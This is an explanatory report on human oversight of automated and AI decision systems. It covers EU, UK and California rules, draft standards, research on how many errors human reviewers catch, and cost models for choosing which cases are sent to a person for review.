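The EU has stricter rules for companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to do equivalent harm. This requires a person in the loop, even if the worker consents to an automated decision. For other significant decisions, workers can ask for a human review and must receive a written reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the system must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. Article 26 of the AI Act lacks this protection against dismissal, which would have helped the Polish advisers.

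Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all but four missed the deadline. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, because Haász (2026) files the same news under those countries in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About half of the others were debating legislation on the eve of the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so a delivery company has to check the law in each country where it operates.

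National rules can go further for ordinary employees too. Article 2(11) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces, lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better and encourage collective agreements that do the same. An employer with a works council or a union agreement may find its most specific duty in those laws or agreements.

### Britain and California

The United Kingdom has moved away from the EU's prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR, and the new provisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't set a minimum review time per case or a required rate of disagreement with the system,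 but ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

Failing the test also has different consequences in the EU and Britain. In the EU, a weak reviewer can make the decision unlawful. In Britain, an organisation may generally still take significant decisions by automated means, but it must tell people about them and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin.

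In the United States, the rules depend on the state. California's privacy regulator has one of the clearest definitions of human involvement, in regulations that won final approval in September 2025. They cover larger for-profit businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. Businesses already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. The technology falls outside these rules if a person:

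- knows how to interpret its output and use it in the decision;
- reviews that output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision.

If the reviewer fails any of these conditions, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, unless an exception applies, let them opt out. One exception covers a hiring tool the business uses only to assess ability to do the job, provided it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. California's second condition is especially useful to employers elsewhere, because a recruiter who looks only at the score doesn't meet it.

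### The draft standards

Formal standards could eventually turn the AI Act's general wording into procedures, but the two main ones on oversight are drafts. One of them, ISO/IEC 42105, is an international guidance document for all types of organisation. The German standards body's entry for it, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), lists 16 February 2026 as the deadline for public comments on the draft. The document would help an employer design oversight, but because it is guidance, following it would not prove compliance with the Act.

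The European draft, prEN 18229-3, has a closer link to the law. Once the EU cites a standard of this kind in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. The British draft for comment is dated 30 July 2026 (BSI, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and the German enquiry closed on 7 October. If the enquiry is positive, CEN and CENELEC (2025) will shorten the procedure by skipping the formal vote and leaving the comments for the next version. The first edition could therefore come out with known weaknesses.

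The table of contents of CEN/CENELEC's draft standard sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, so its drafters accept that retrospective review can be part of oversight under Article 14. The draft also has sections on reaction time, cases where real-time intervention isn't technically feasible, testing for automation bias, and keeping reviewers of biometric matches independent. It is mainly for providers, so an employer will probably encounter the standard through its supplier's instructions.

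In the meantime, a guideline from Spain's AI supervisory agency offers practical recommendations (AESIA, 2025). For human oversight, it refers readers to part 1 of the European standard, which has since become a standard on logging alone. Part 3 now covers oversight.

### A system that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company receives 400 applications for a job and has time for 20 interviews. It buys a system that scores and ranks the applications. The table shows how five arrangements would fare under the data protection rules of the EU, the UK and California, assuming the company is large enough for California's rules to apply.

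| Arrangement | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop: the system rejects everyone below a cut-off | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with notice and related rights |
| Over the loop: a manager sets the cut-off and reviews monthly totals | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with notice and related rights |
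| On the loop: rejections go out after 24 hours unless a recruiter objects | Same prohibition for every rejection that nobody examined | Safeguards needed for those rejections | Notice and related rights needed |
| In the loop in name: a recruiter sees only the ranking and approves 380 rejections at once | Probably prohibited, by analogy with SCHUFA | Probably needs the safeguards | Notice and related rights needed |
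| In the loop in substance: a recruiter reads every application with its score and can invite anyone | Lawful | Outside the rules on solely automated decisions | Outside these rules |

The EU's exceptions give this company little help. It can hardly call automated rejection necessary when reading 400 applications for three minutes each takes 20 hours. The case for necessity gets stronger with more applications, and European data protection regulators accepted in 2018 guidelines that an employer with tens of thousands of them might need an automated first sift. Consent is also doubtful, because applicants who think they will lose the job by refusing aren't choosing freely.

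Two popular ways of saving time also fail in the EU. If a recruiter reads a random tenth of the 380 rejections, the other 342 are still solely automated. Replacing the AI with a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone with less than three years' experience, doesn't avoid Article 22, which covers automated processing of any kind. The company can still use the ranking to decide the order in which a recruiter reads the applications, as long as the recruiter gives the last ones proper attention and hasn't filled the 20 places before reaching them.

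Once the AI Act's duties apply, even an employer with a valid GDPR exception will need trained people with the power to override the system, so it will not be able to leave everyone out of the loop. A very large employer that relies on the contract exception could then lawfully keep people on the loop, provided that applicants can also have a person look at their case on request.

### What the law leaves open

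None of these laws specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but sets no detection rate, and Article 26 requires competence and training but sets no training hours or maximum caseload. The company's recruiter could spend three minutes or 30 seconds on each application, and no rule here clearly sets the point at which review stops being meaningful.

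The EDPS briefing gives the most developed answer from a European authority. It calls oversight meaningful if it improves the quality of decisions, and effective if it has a tangible positive impact, for example by preventing harm. It adopts four conditions from earlier research, under which the reviewer must have a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, real freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. An employer can check the first two fairly easily by looking at the software. The other two depend on how managers treat reviewers who disagree with the software. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated welfare debt notices, staff had the power to stop wrong notices, but performance targets rewarded them for the number they sent.

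Meeting the four conditions doesn't guarantee a good result, because a reviewer with all the authority the law requires may still approve a discriminatory ranking. The briefing describes an experiment by the Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

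*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that regulators will find it hard to ensure effective human oversight with a checklist. They could add requirements on skills or shift length almost without end, and an organisation could tick off every one without reducing the risk. It is also unclear how often anyone should reassess the oversight arrangement.

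Two employers could satisfy the same checklist and get very different results. If the ranking misplaces 40 of the 400 applicants, a reviewer who catches 80% of these errors leaves 8, and one who catches 10% leaves 36. The law also doesn't establish whether 8 is acceptable, since "commensurate" sets no level of risk that applicants or workers must tolerate.

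## Estimating how many errors a reviewer will catch

No law sets a detection rate, so an organisation that wants a person to check its AI system has to estimate how many errors that person will stop. Experiments suggest that even a competent employee will not always catch most of them, and that the share caught depends on the kind of error, how often it occurs and what the employee has to work with.

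### Missed errors and false overrides

Psychologists analyze this kind of work using signal detection theory, which was applied early on to radar operators deciding whether a blip was an aircraft. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI. The signals are the system's inaccurate or unfair outputs, which the reviewer has to distinguish from the sound ones. A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong result (a missed error) or by reversing a correct one (a false override).

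In the invented repairs desk example, the system rated 50 of 1,000 reports wrongly, and the coordinator overturned 16 ratings.

| | Coordinator overturns | Coordinator accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's rating is wrong | 8 (caught) | 42 (missed errors) | 50 |
| System's rating is right | 8 (false overrides) | 942 | 950 |

The detection rate is 8 out of 50, or 16%, and the false-override rate is 8 out of 950, or 0.8%. All 8 catches were among the 10 hazards that the system had rated as routine, so the detection rate for those hazards is 80%. For routine jobs rated as urgent, it is zero. An organisation that asks for a single detection rate could get 16% or 80% from the same work, so it should estimate a rate for each kind of error.

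Neither rate is much use alone, since a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every error. If the system gets a share *e* of cases wrong, the reviewer catches a share *d* of those errors and wrongly reverses a share *f* of the correct results, then the share still wrong after review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Review reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct results the reviewer wrongly reverses. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors and wrongly reverses 2% of correct results. If the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the reviewer removes 40 and adds 19, leaving 29. If a better system makes only 10 errors, the same reviewer removes 8 and adds about 20, leaving 22. Review now increases the number of errors because the better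 system leaves few for the reviewer to catch.

### Why two 90% checks seldom make 99%

As with the two reviewers of a biometric match, two checks that each stop 90% of errors will together stop 99% only if they miss errors independently. In practice, the errors the first check misses tend to be the hard ones to catch. If the second check misses half of those, the two together stop 95% of all errors.

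If two checks each miss a share *q* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, both will miss the same error *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*) of the time. With *q* at 10% and a fairly modest correlation of 0.3, this is 3.7%, nearly four times the 1% for independent checks. Adding a second reviewer also increases false overrides. If either reviewer can reverse a result, and each independently makes a wrong reversal 2% of the time, together they wrongly reverse almost 4% of results.

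The 99% figure is also misleading when the "checks" are an AI system and a person who each get 90% of yes-or-no cases right. Even if their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 18% of cases, and together they reach 99% only if the person picks the right answer in every disagreement. A person who always trusts their own judgement, or always follows the system, gets 90% right. Someone who picks the right answer in two out of three disagreements gets 93%.

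### What happens when people and AI decide together

For several years the main summary of the evidence was *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. The paper put the differences on a common scale, Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

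Across 370 comparisons, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the finding applies directly to human reviewers.

The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One team tested the same set-up on several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are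 also good at judging when to overrule the AI, but they did not test this.

Performance also depended on the task. Human-AI combinations showed a loss when people had to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), as most reviewers do. They showed a small gain when people created content, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers released a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers only generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code. They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the figures, and they will keep updating the results. The 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier set, but the pattern is the same. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the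 AI (*g* = −0.35). Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each step.

Of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis, only 171 could show whether the person added anything to the AI, because the other experiments never measured the AI alone. Employers can easily leave out the same measurement. A company that compares its recruiters' results before and after they get a ranking tool will probably see an improvement, and may credit the recruiters' judgement for gains the tool would have made without them.

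These averages combine accuracy, quality and speed, so they are not detection rates. Results also varied widely between experiments, and a reviewer who lowers average accuracy may still stop the few errors that would injure someone. Even so, where the system is already better at the task than the reviewer, an organisation should expect case-by-case approval to reduce accuracy somewhat unless it has a specific reason to think otherwise.

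Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further, arguing that most evidence shows no improvement in outcomes from letting officials override an algorithm, and that explaining the algorithm to them doesn't help either. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, read the research as mixed and cite cases in which operators did find a system's errors. The difference between the hotel review and bird results suggests that both can be right, because permission to override does little by itself but helps a good deal when the person is better at the task than the system.

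### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's answer too readily, is the best-known reason reviewers miss errors. A reviewer who copies a system that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, but will miss all the errors the review is meant to catch.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people agree with an AI's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. A recruiter who reads the application before opening the AI's score therefore gives a more independent check, but a slower one, because the recruiter has to judge every application in full. Some reviewers instead trust the system too little or themselves too much, which produces false overrides.

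Reviewers' attention also fades. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them within the first half-hour. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where oversight fails if the job is so dull that even a conscientious person can't help daydreaming. Reviewing finished work avoids the long empty stretches but is repetitive. The university tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed for three months called their weekly reading of AI chats "boring" and "like a chore". Users of agents that keep asking for permission get "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. An organisation that tests its reviewers for only twenty minutes, when they are fresh, will therefore overestimate how many errors they catch in normal work.

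People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Signal detection theory explains why this need not be carelessness. Every case raises some suspicion, and the reviewer must decide how much is enough to overturn the result. The table shows three choices of this threshold by reviewers of equal ability. It assumes that suspicion follows one bell curve for correct results and another for wrong ones, with averages two standard deviations apart.

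| When the reviewer overturns | Errors caught, of 50 | Correct results reversed, of 950 | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| On slight suspicion | 42 | 151 | 159 |
| On moderate suspicion | 25 | 22 | 47 |
| Only when nearly certain | 8 | 1 | 43 |

The last reviewer misses 84% of the system's errors but still leaves the fewest mistakes overall. Someone who tries to be right as often as possible and has learned that the system rarely errs will drift towards reviewing the same way.

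Whether it is the right behaviour depends on what the mistakes cost. To keep the total cost as low as possible, a reviewer should overturn a result when the evidence for an error, expressed as a likelihood ratio, exceeds

(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a false override)/(cost of a missed error)

where *p* is the probability of an error before looking at the case. With *p* at 1% and equal costs, the evidence must favour an error by 99 to 1. If missing a hazard costs fifty times as much as a wasted call-out, about 2 to 1 is enough. Employers can therefore raise the detection rate by telling reviewers which mistakes matter most, but they pay for it in false overrides. To improve both rates at once, they have to make errors easier to tell apart from correct results, with better information, more time or more skill.

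The last mechanism is effort. A better system gives its reviewer less reason to work hard. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this with a recruiter who gets a signal from an AI about a candidate and can either trust it or spend effort to find out the truth. If that effort is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct decision, investigating is worthwhile only when the signal leaves the chance that the candidate is good between 10% and 90%. As the AI improves, more signals fall outside that range, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates and misses the AI's mistakes about the rest. The joint accuracy of the recruiter and the AI can therefore fall as the AI improves, then rise again as the AI approaches perfection.

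Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, and told the recruiters to select on mathematical ability alone, so he knew the right answer for every candidate. One group got an AI that was right about 85% of the time, another got one that was right about 75% of the time, a third got a perfect AI, and a fourth got none. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, practised with it on eight applications with feedback, and then judged 32 without feedback for a bonus of up to $20.

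The recruiters with the 85% system were less accurate than those with the 75% system. Those with the weaker system spent longer on each application and were less inclined to accept its recommendation automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

This result doesn't justify buying a worse system. The experiment lasted about an hour, covered one narrow judgement, and runs against the general pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis, where people gained more from an AI that outperformed them. The safer conclusion is that a reviewer can contribute less when the system improves, even if the two together perform better.

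### A case where recruiters made the results fairer

Real recruitment data are more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list before running their own searches, or skip it.

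Kaya and Bogers measured bias as a woman's chance of selection divided by a man's, so 1 means equal chances. Contacting only the AI's top candidates would have given a ratio of 0.70. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the AI's list and 0.85 for those who looked at it first. Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for candidates they picked from it and 0.88 for those they found afterwards by searching.

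Women remained underrepresented in every arrangement, but the recruiters chose more fairly than the AI did. Many reviewers can only accept or reject the names on a list, but these recruiters could also search the database and add candidates the AI had left out. Their choices were also fairer at the stages where they gave candidates more attention. The ratio was higher among candidates whose CVs they opened than among those they only saw, and highest among those they contacted.

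The recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often based on the job's difficulty and sector, so the advantage over searching alone may partly reflect the jobs rather than the method. The ratio also does not show how many unfair recommendations a recruiter recognised, because it compares whole sets of candidates, and two sets with the same ratio can contain very different people.

### What a reviewer needs

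The European Data Protection Supervisor adopted its four conditions for oversight from Sterz and colleagues. For someone planning a job, they mean that a reviewer needs information, authority, time, skill and willingness. Having more of one doesn't make up for lacking another. For example, an expert with no access to the file will miss the same errors as a novice.

Reviewers can catch only errors they have enough information to detect. If a tenant reports a gas leak as a cold radiator, a reviewer who sees only that report can't tell there is a leak. Reviewers also need authority that works in practice. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't function or interventions that colleagues routinely ignore.

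**Time.** According to company documents obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged requests in which the treatment didn't match the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Former employees said the doctors signed without opening the patients' files. One doctor rejected 121,000 requests in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

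Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. In a public statement, Cigna (2023) did not address the 1.2 seconds, but added that the software only matched codes and was neither AI nor an algorithm. The company said the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, led to denials for less than 1% of its claims, and kept nobody from getting care because it came after treatment.

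No court has settled the dispute. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some claims in the lawsuit and let the rest proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). An August 2026 filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) shows the two sides still exchanging documents.

A person needs the same time to read a file whether or not the software counts as AI. If the reported average is right, the doctors must have caught almost none of the errors that only the file would reveal. Some of the rejections were wrong, though not necessarily most, because a low detection rate does little damage when the system makes few errors. Cigna refused to pay for one patient's $350 vitamin D test, and a second Cigna doctor missed the error on appeal, upholding the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside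 doctor who read the medical record then found the test justified.

Reviewers can lose the ability to do the work once a system does it for them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi trace this worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice when they have to step in.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) found a possible example in medicine, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopies. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after.

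A change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop of six percentage points in a few months, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without the AI. A drop that large and fast would be alarming if the AI caused it. The study also measured how well doctors find growths unaided, which is related to catching the AI's mistakes but is a different skill. The result is a good reason to keep reviewers in practice by giving them some cases without the system, but it isn't enough to predict how fast a repairs coordinator would get worse.

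Reviewers may be more willing to look for some errors than for others. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced graders to oversee an AI that marked student tests. One grader concentrated on tests with full marks, which seemed the efficient way to find undeserved points, but felt bad about taking points away. Another looked for students whom the AI had marked too harshly and found the work more satisfying. An employer who wants reviewers to catch both generous and harsh marking may have to assign both tasks explicitly.

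### Whether better design would help

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the usual way of building AI agents wears down the abilities that oversight needs, and that companies could do much to prevent it. They want developers to add points where the user has to stop and think, and screens that help users who have lost track regain an overview. They also want employers to train reviewers to recognise fatigue, rotate them before their attention lapses and give them ways to maintain their expertise. The proposals follow sensibly from the mechanisms above, but this is a position paper, with no measurement of how many more errors reviewers would catch if they were adopted.

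The grading workshops tested what people do when asked to oversee an AI. The 12 graders had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Most marked the answers again and compared their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout looked so much like an ordinary exam that they "reverted to old habits".

In the screens they then designed, two of the four groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual tests so that nobody would feel obliged to go through them all. All four groups added ways to sort or group the answers, and some wanted to see how confident the AI was. Faas and colleagues recorded how the graders worked, how they felt and what they designed, but did not count the errors they found, so we don't know whether the new screens would raise the detection rate.

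The three-month study tried some of these ideas. From the ninth week, the eight tutors worked with six changes, including a filter for choosing which chats to read and a page for sharing odd cases with each other. They liked these two best, and in questionnaires all but one reported a stronger sense of mastery. They remained unsure whether their comments changed anything. This study, too, measured how people experienced the work, and eight people are too few for statistical tests.

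It also found that the tutors disagreed about what the assistant should have done. One noticed that they had treated the same behaviour as a problem in one chat and as the opposite in another. A detection rate is meaningless until someone decides what counts as an error. Screen design can't settle that, and if managers don't define an error, each reviewer will use their own definition.

The evidence on explanations, a popular remedy, has shifted. The 2024 meta-analysis found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance more when the AI explained its answers, but this doesn't show that they got better at rejecting wrong ones. Sterz and colleagues describe a different approach, in which the system offers a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one, and the person chooses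 from it. This improved the combined accuracy of person and AI on some tasks, perhaps because the person still had a real decision to make.

### Choosing a cautious starting estimate

An organisation usually has to choose its form of oversight before it can measure its own reviewers, and none of these studies gives a detection rate it could use. It can estimate one roughly from its own records. The housing association could run the system on old repair reports whose true urgency it now knows, pick out the ones the system gets wrong, and look up how the coordinators rated those reports at the time, without AI.

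The coordinators' accuracy on hazards the system underrated is more informative than their general accuracy, because it accounts for mistakes they share with the system. If the system underrates 10 hazards and the coordinators had rated 8 of them correctly, the first estimate is 80%. But with only ten cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so a cautious planner starts from 44% or reviews more records.

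The next step is to lower the figure to reflect the conditions of the real job. When the coordinators made those old ratings, they had no system's answer in front of them, and they saw more hazards, which helped keep them alert. Nobody has established a general rule for how much to lower the figure, but halving it to 22% is a defensible judgement. If the coordinator has time to read only 210 of the 300 daily reports, and the rest go out unread, the estimate falls by another 30%, to about 15%. The estimate should be zero from the start for errors that nothing on the screen would reveal.

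A cautious estimate assumes a high rate of false overrides. The same records show how often the coordinators got a report wrong that the system gets right, and the association can use that share without a discount. A coordinator who defers to the system will make fewer false overrides but also catch fewer errors, so the two pessimistic figures are unlikely to both come true. Planning with both shows whether the choice would still be sound if the reviewer performed poorly.

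The association can then work out the detection rate it needs. In the earlier gas leak example, the expected harm was £100 per case and a check cost £10, so checking breaks even at a detection rate of 10%, ignoring the cost of false overrides. An estimate of 15% is only a little above that. If a check cost £30, the association would need a rate of 30%, and it should not rely on the reviewer until it has measured the rate by placing known wrong cases ("seeded errors") among real ones.

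Where there are no old records, or where an error could kill someone, it is safest to start by assuming the reviewer will catch no errors. If the association would not accept the system's risks on that assumption, it needs another safeguard, such as the form that sends every mention of gas straight to the emergency line.

An estimate applies only to the version of the system it was made for. Suppose an update cuts underrated hazards from 10 to 2 in every 1,000 reports. At 300 reports a day, the coordinator would then see about three per working week instead of three a day. The remaining ones are probably harder to recognise, and the coordinator has less reason to expect them, so the association should lower its estimate until it has tested the new version.

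## Deciding which cases go to a person

Once an organisation has estimated how many errors its reviewers catch and how many correct results they reverse, it can work out which cases are worth checking. Under selective review, it sends some cases to a person, picking them by risk, uncertainty or chance, and lets the rest take effect without a check. Where the law requires a person to decide every case, as EU law usually does for rejected job applicants, the organisation can only choose which cases get a longer look.

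### When a check pays for itself

Suppose the system's result in a single case has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong result causes a loss of *L* if nobody stops it. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*.

A check costs *c*. At a detection rate of *d*, an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L* remains. At a false-override rate of *f*, with each false override costing *K*, the check also adds an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*fK*. The check is worthwhile if these three amounts come to less than *pL*, which simplifies to:

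*pdL* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fK*

The left side is the loss the check should prevent, and the right side is the cost of the check plus the expected damage from false overrides.

The figures below describe an invented insurance office whose AI system decides 1,000 claims a day.

| Symbol | Meaning | Claims office |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the system's decision is wrong | 2% on average |
| *d* | Detection rate | 50% |
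| *L* | Loss from a missed error | $400 |
| *c* | Cost of a check | $2 (four minutes of a reviewer's time) |
| *f* | False-override rate | 1% |
| *K* | Loss from a false override | $400 |

Solving the inequality for *p* gives a threshold of (*c* + *fK*)/(*dL* + *fK*). For this office that is 6/204, or about 2.9%, so the average claim, with a 2% chance of error, isn't worth checking. If reviewers checked every claim anyway, they would catch 10 of the 20 daily errors and save $4,000. The checks would cost $2,000 and the false overrides another $3,920, leaving the office $1,920 a day worse off. Even if the reviewers worked for nothing, the office would gain only $80 a day, because the false overrides would cancel out most of the savings.

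Now suppose the office can pick out 100 doubtful claims, each with a 10% chance of error. Checking only those saves $2,000 and costs $200 in wages and $360 in false overrides, for a net gain of $1,440 a day. The other 900 claims contain the remaining 10 errors, or one in every 90, and checking them all would lose $3,360 a day.

The threshold depends heavily on the estimates. If reviewers caught 80% of errors, it would fall to 1.9% and checking every claim would pay. If they caught 20%, it would rise to 7.1%. If a missed error cost $4,000 instead of $400, a claim with a 0.3% chance of error would be worth checking.

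The office also needs *d* and *f* for the claims it would send to reviewers, since claims that are hard for the system may be hard for people too. If reviewers caught only 30% of the errors in the doubtful claims and wrongly reversed 3% of the correct decisions, the daily gain of $1,440 would become a loss of $80.

*L* should include the claimant's losses as well as the insurer's. If the office counts only its own money, a wrongly refused claim will look like a saving. When a loss is hard to price, a manager can instead work out how large it would have to be to justify a check. For a claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance of error, a check is worthwhile if a missed error would cost more than about $12,000. A manager who can't put a figure on leaving a family homeless after a fire can probably still say that the loss is greater than that.

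### Estimating the chance of error in one case

Tests on old claims can provide the average error rate, but choosing which claims go to a person requires a separate *p* for each claim, or at least for each group of similar claims. The office could estimate *p* from past error rates for each type of claim, or from the confidence scores that many AI systems produce. A common method with a language model is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree.

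A score is calibrated if errors occur as often as it implies. Suppose the office reviews 500 past claims that the system scored as having a 1% chance of error. If about 5 of them were wrong, the score is calibrated at that level. If 20 were wrong, the true rate is 4%, and an office that trusted the score would have let through claims it should have checked.

Besides being calibrated, the scores have to separate the claims that are likely to be wrong from the rest. A system that gave every claim a 2% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated at this office but useless for choosing which ones a person should check.

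*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) tested scores based on how often a model's repeated answers agree. Two small language models answered school maths problems, harder maths problems and medical exam questions, 20 times each. More agreement generally meant a better chance of a correct answer on the maths, but it meant very little on the medical questions. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. These models are much weaker than the best current systems, so the percentages won't apply to an office that buys a better one. The method will probably still have the same weakness, because asking again reveals only mistakes that vary between attempts, and a model that misreads a question the same way 20 times gets the highest possible score.

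Treating such a score as calibrated can raise costs considerably. In simulations of 100,000 questions, Saketos and colleagues measured each method's excess cost over an ideal one that knew the true accuracy at every level of agreement. On the medical questions, treating the score as calibrated produced 20 to 65 times the excess cost of their best method, which learned the true accuracy from experts' reviews. On the maths problems, where the score was informative, treating it as calibrated was competitive.

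The office finds out whether a decision was right only if someone checks it, so learning from reviews can go wrong. If the first few claims with a certain score happen to be correct, the office may conclude that the score is safe and stop checking those claims. It then never gets the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues found that a method relying on the average result so far made this mistake. Their own method uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews, so it sends more cases to people at first and fewer as the evidence accumulates.

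Under a similar rule, the claims office would have to examine about 100 claims with a given score and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that their error rate was below 2.9%. Ordinary reviews aren't reliable enough for this, because a reviewer who catches half the errors will make the error rate look half as high as it is. Saketos and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that experts are always right. A real office needs a slower, more thorough check for the claims it uses to estimate *p*, such as having an experienced adjuster read the full file.

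### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Long before language models existed, researchers studied when a machine should hand over a case. In 1970 C. K. Chow, a pattern recognition researcher, derived a rule for when a program that sorts cases into categories should decline to answer, or "reject" the case. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. If rejecting a case is a fifth as bad as making an error, the program should answer only when one category has a probability above 80%.

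In the symbols above, Chow's rule is to send a case to a person when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. This is the break-even rule for a perfect reviewer, who catches every error and never reverses a correct result. At the claims office it would set the threshold at 0.5% instead of 2.9%, so the office would send the average claim to a reviewer and lose money on the review. The basic rule also uses the same cost for every case. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the cost varies by case, which suits an office where a house fire claim takes an hour to check and a broken phone claim takes two minutes.

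Chow assumed that the probabilities were known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), calls the rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data, as nearly all scores are. One alternative in the survey is to cap the share of cases the program may reject and look for the best performance within that limit. This is practical for an office with a fixed number of reviewers, but it doesn't show whether the number of reviewers is right.

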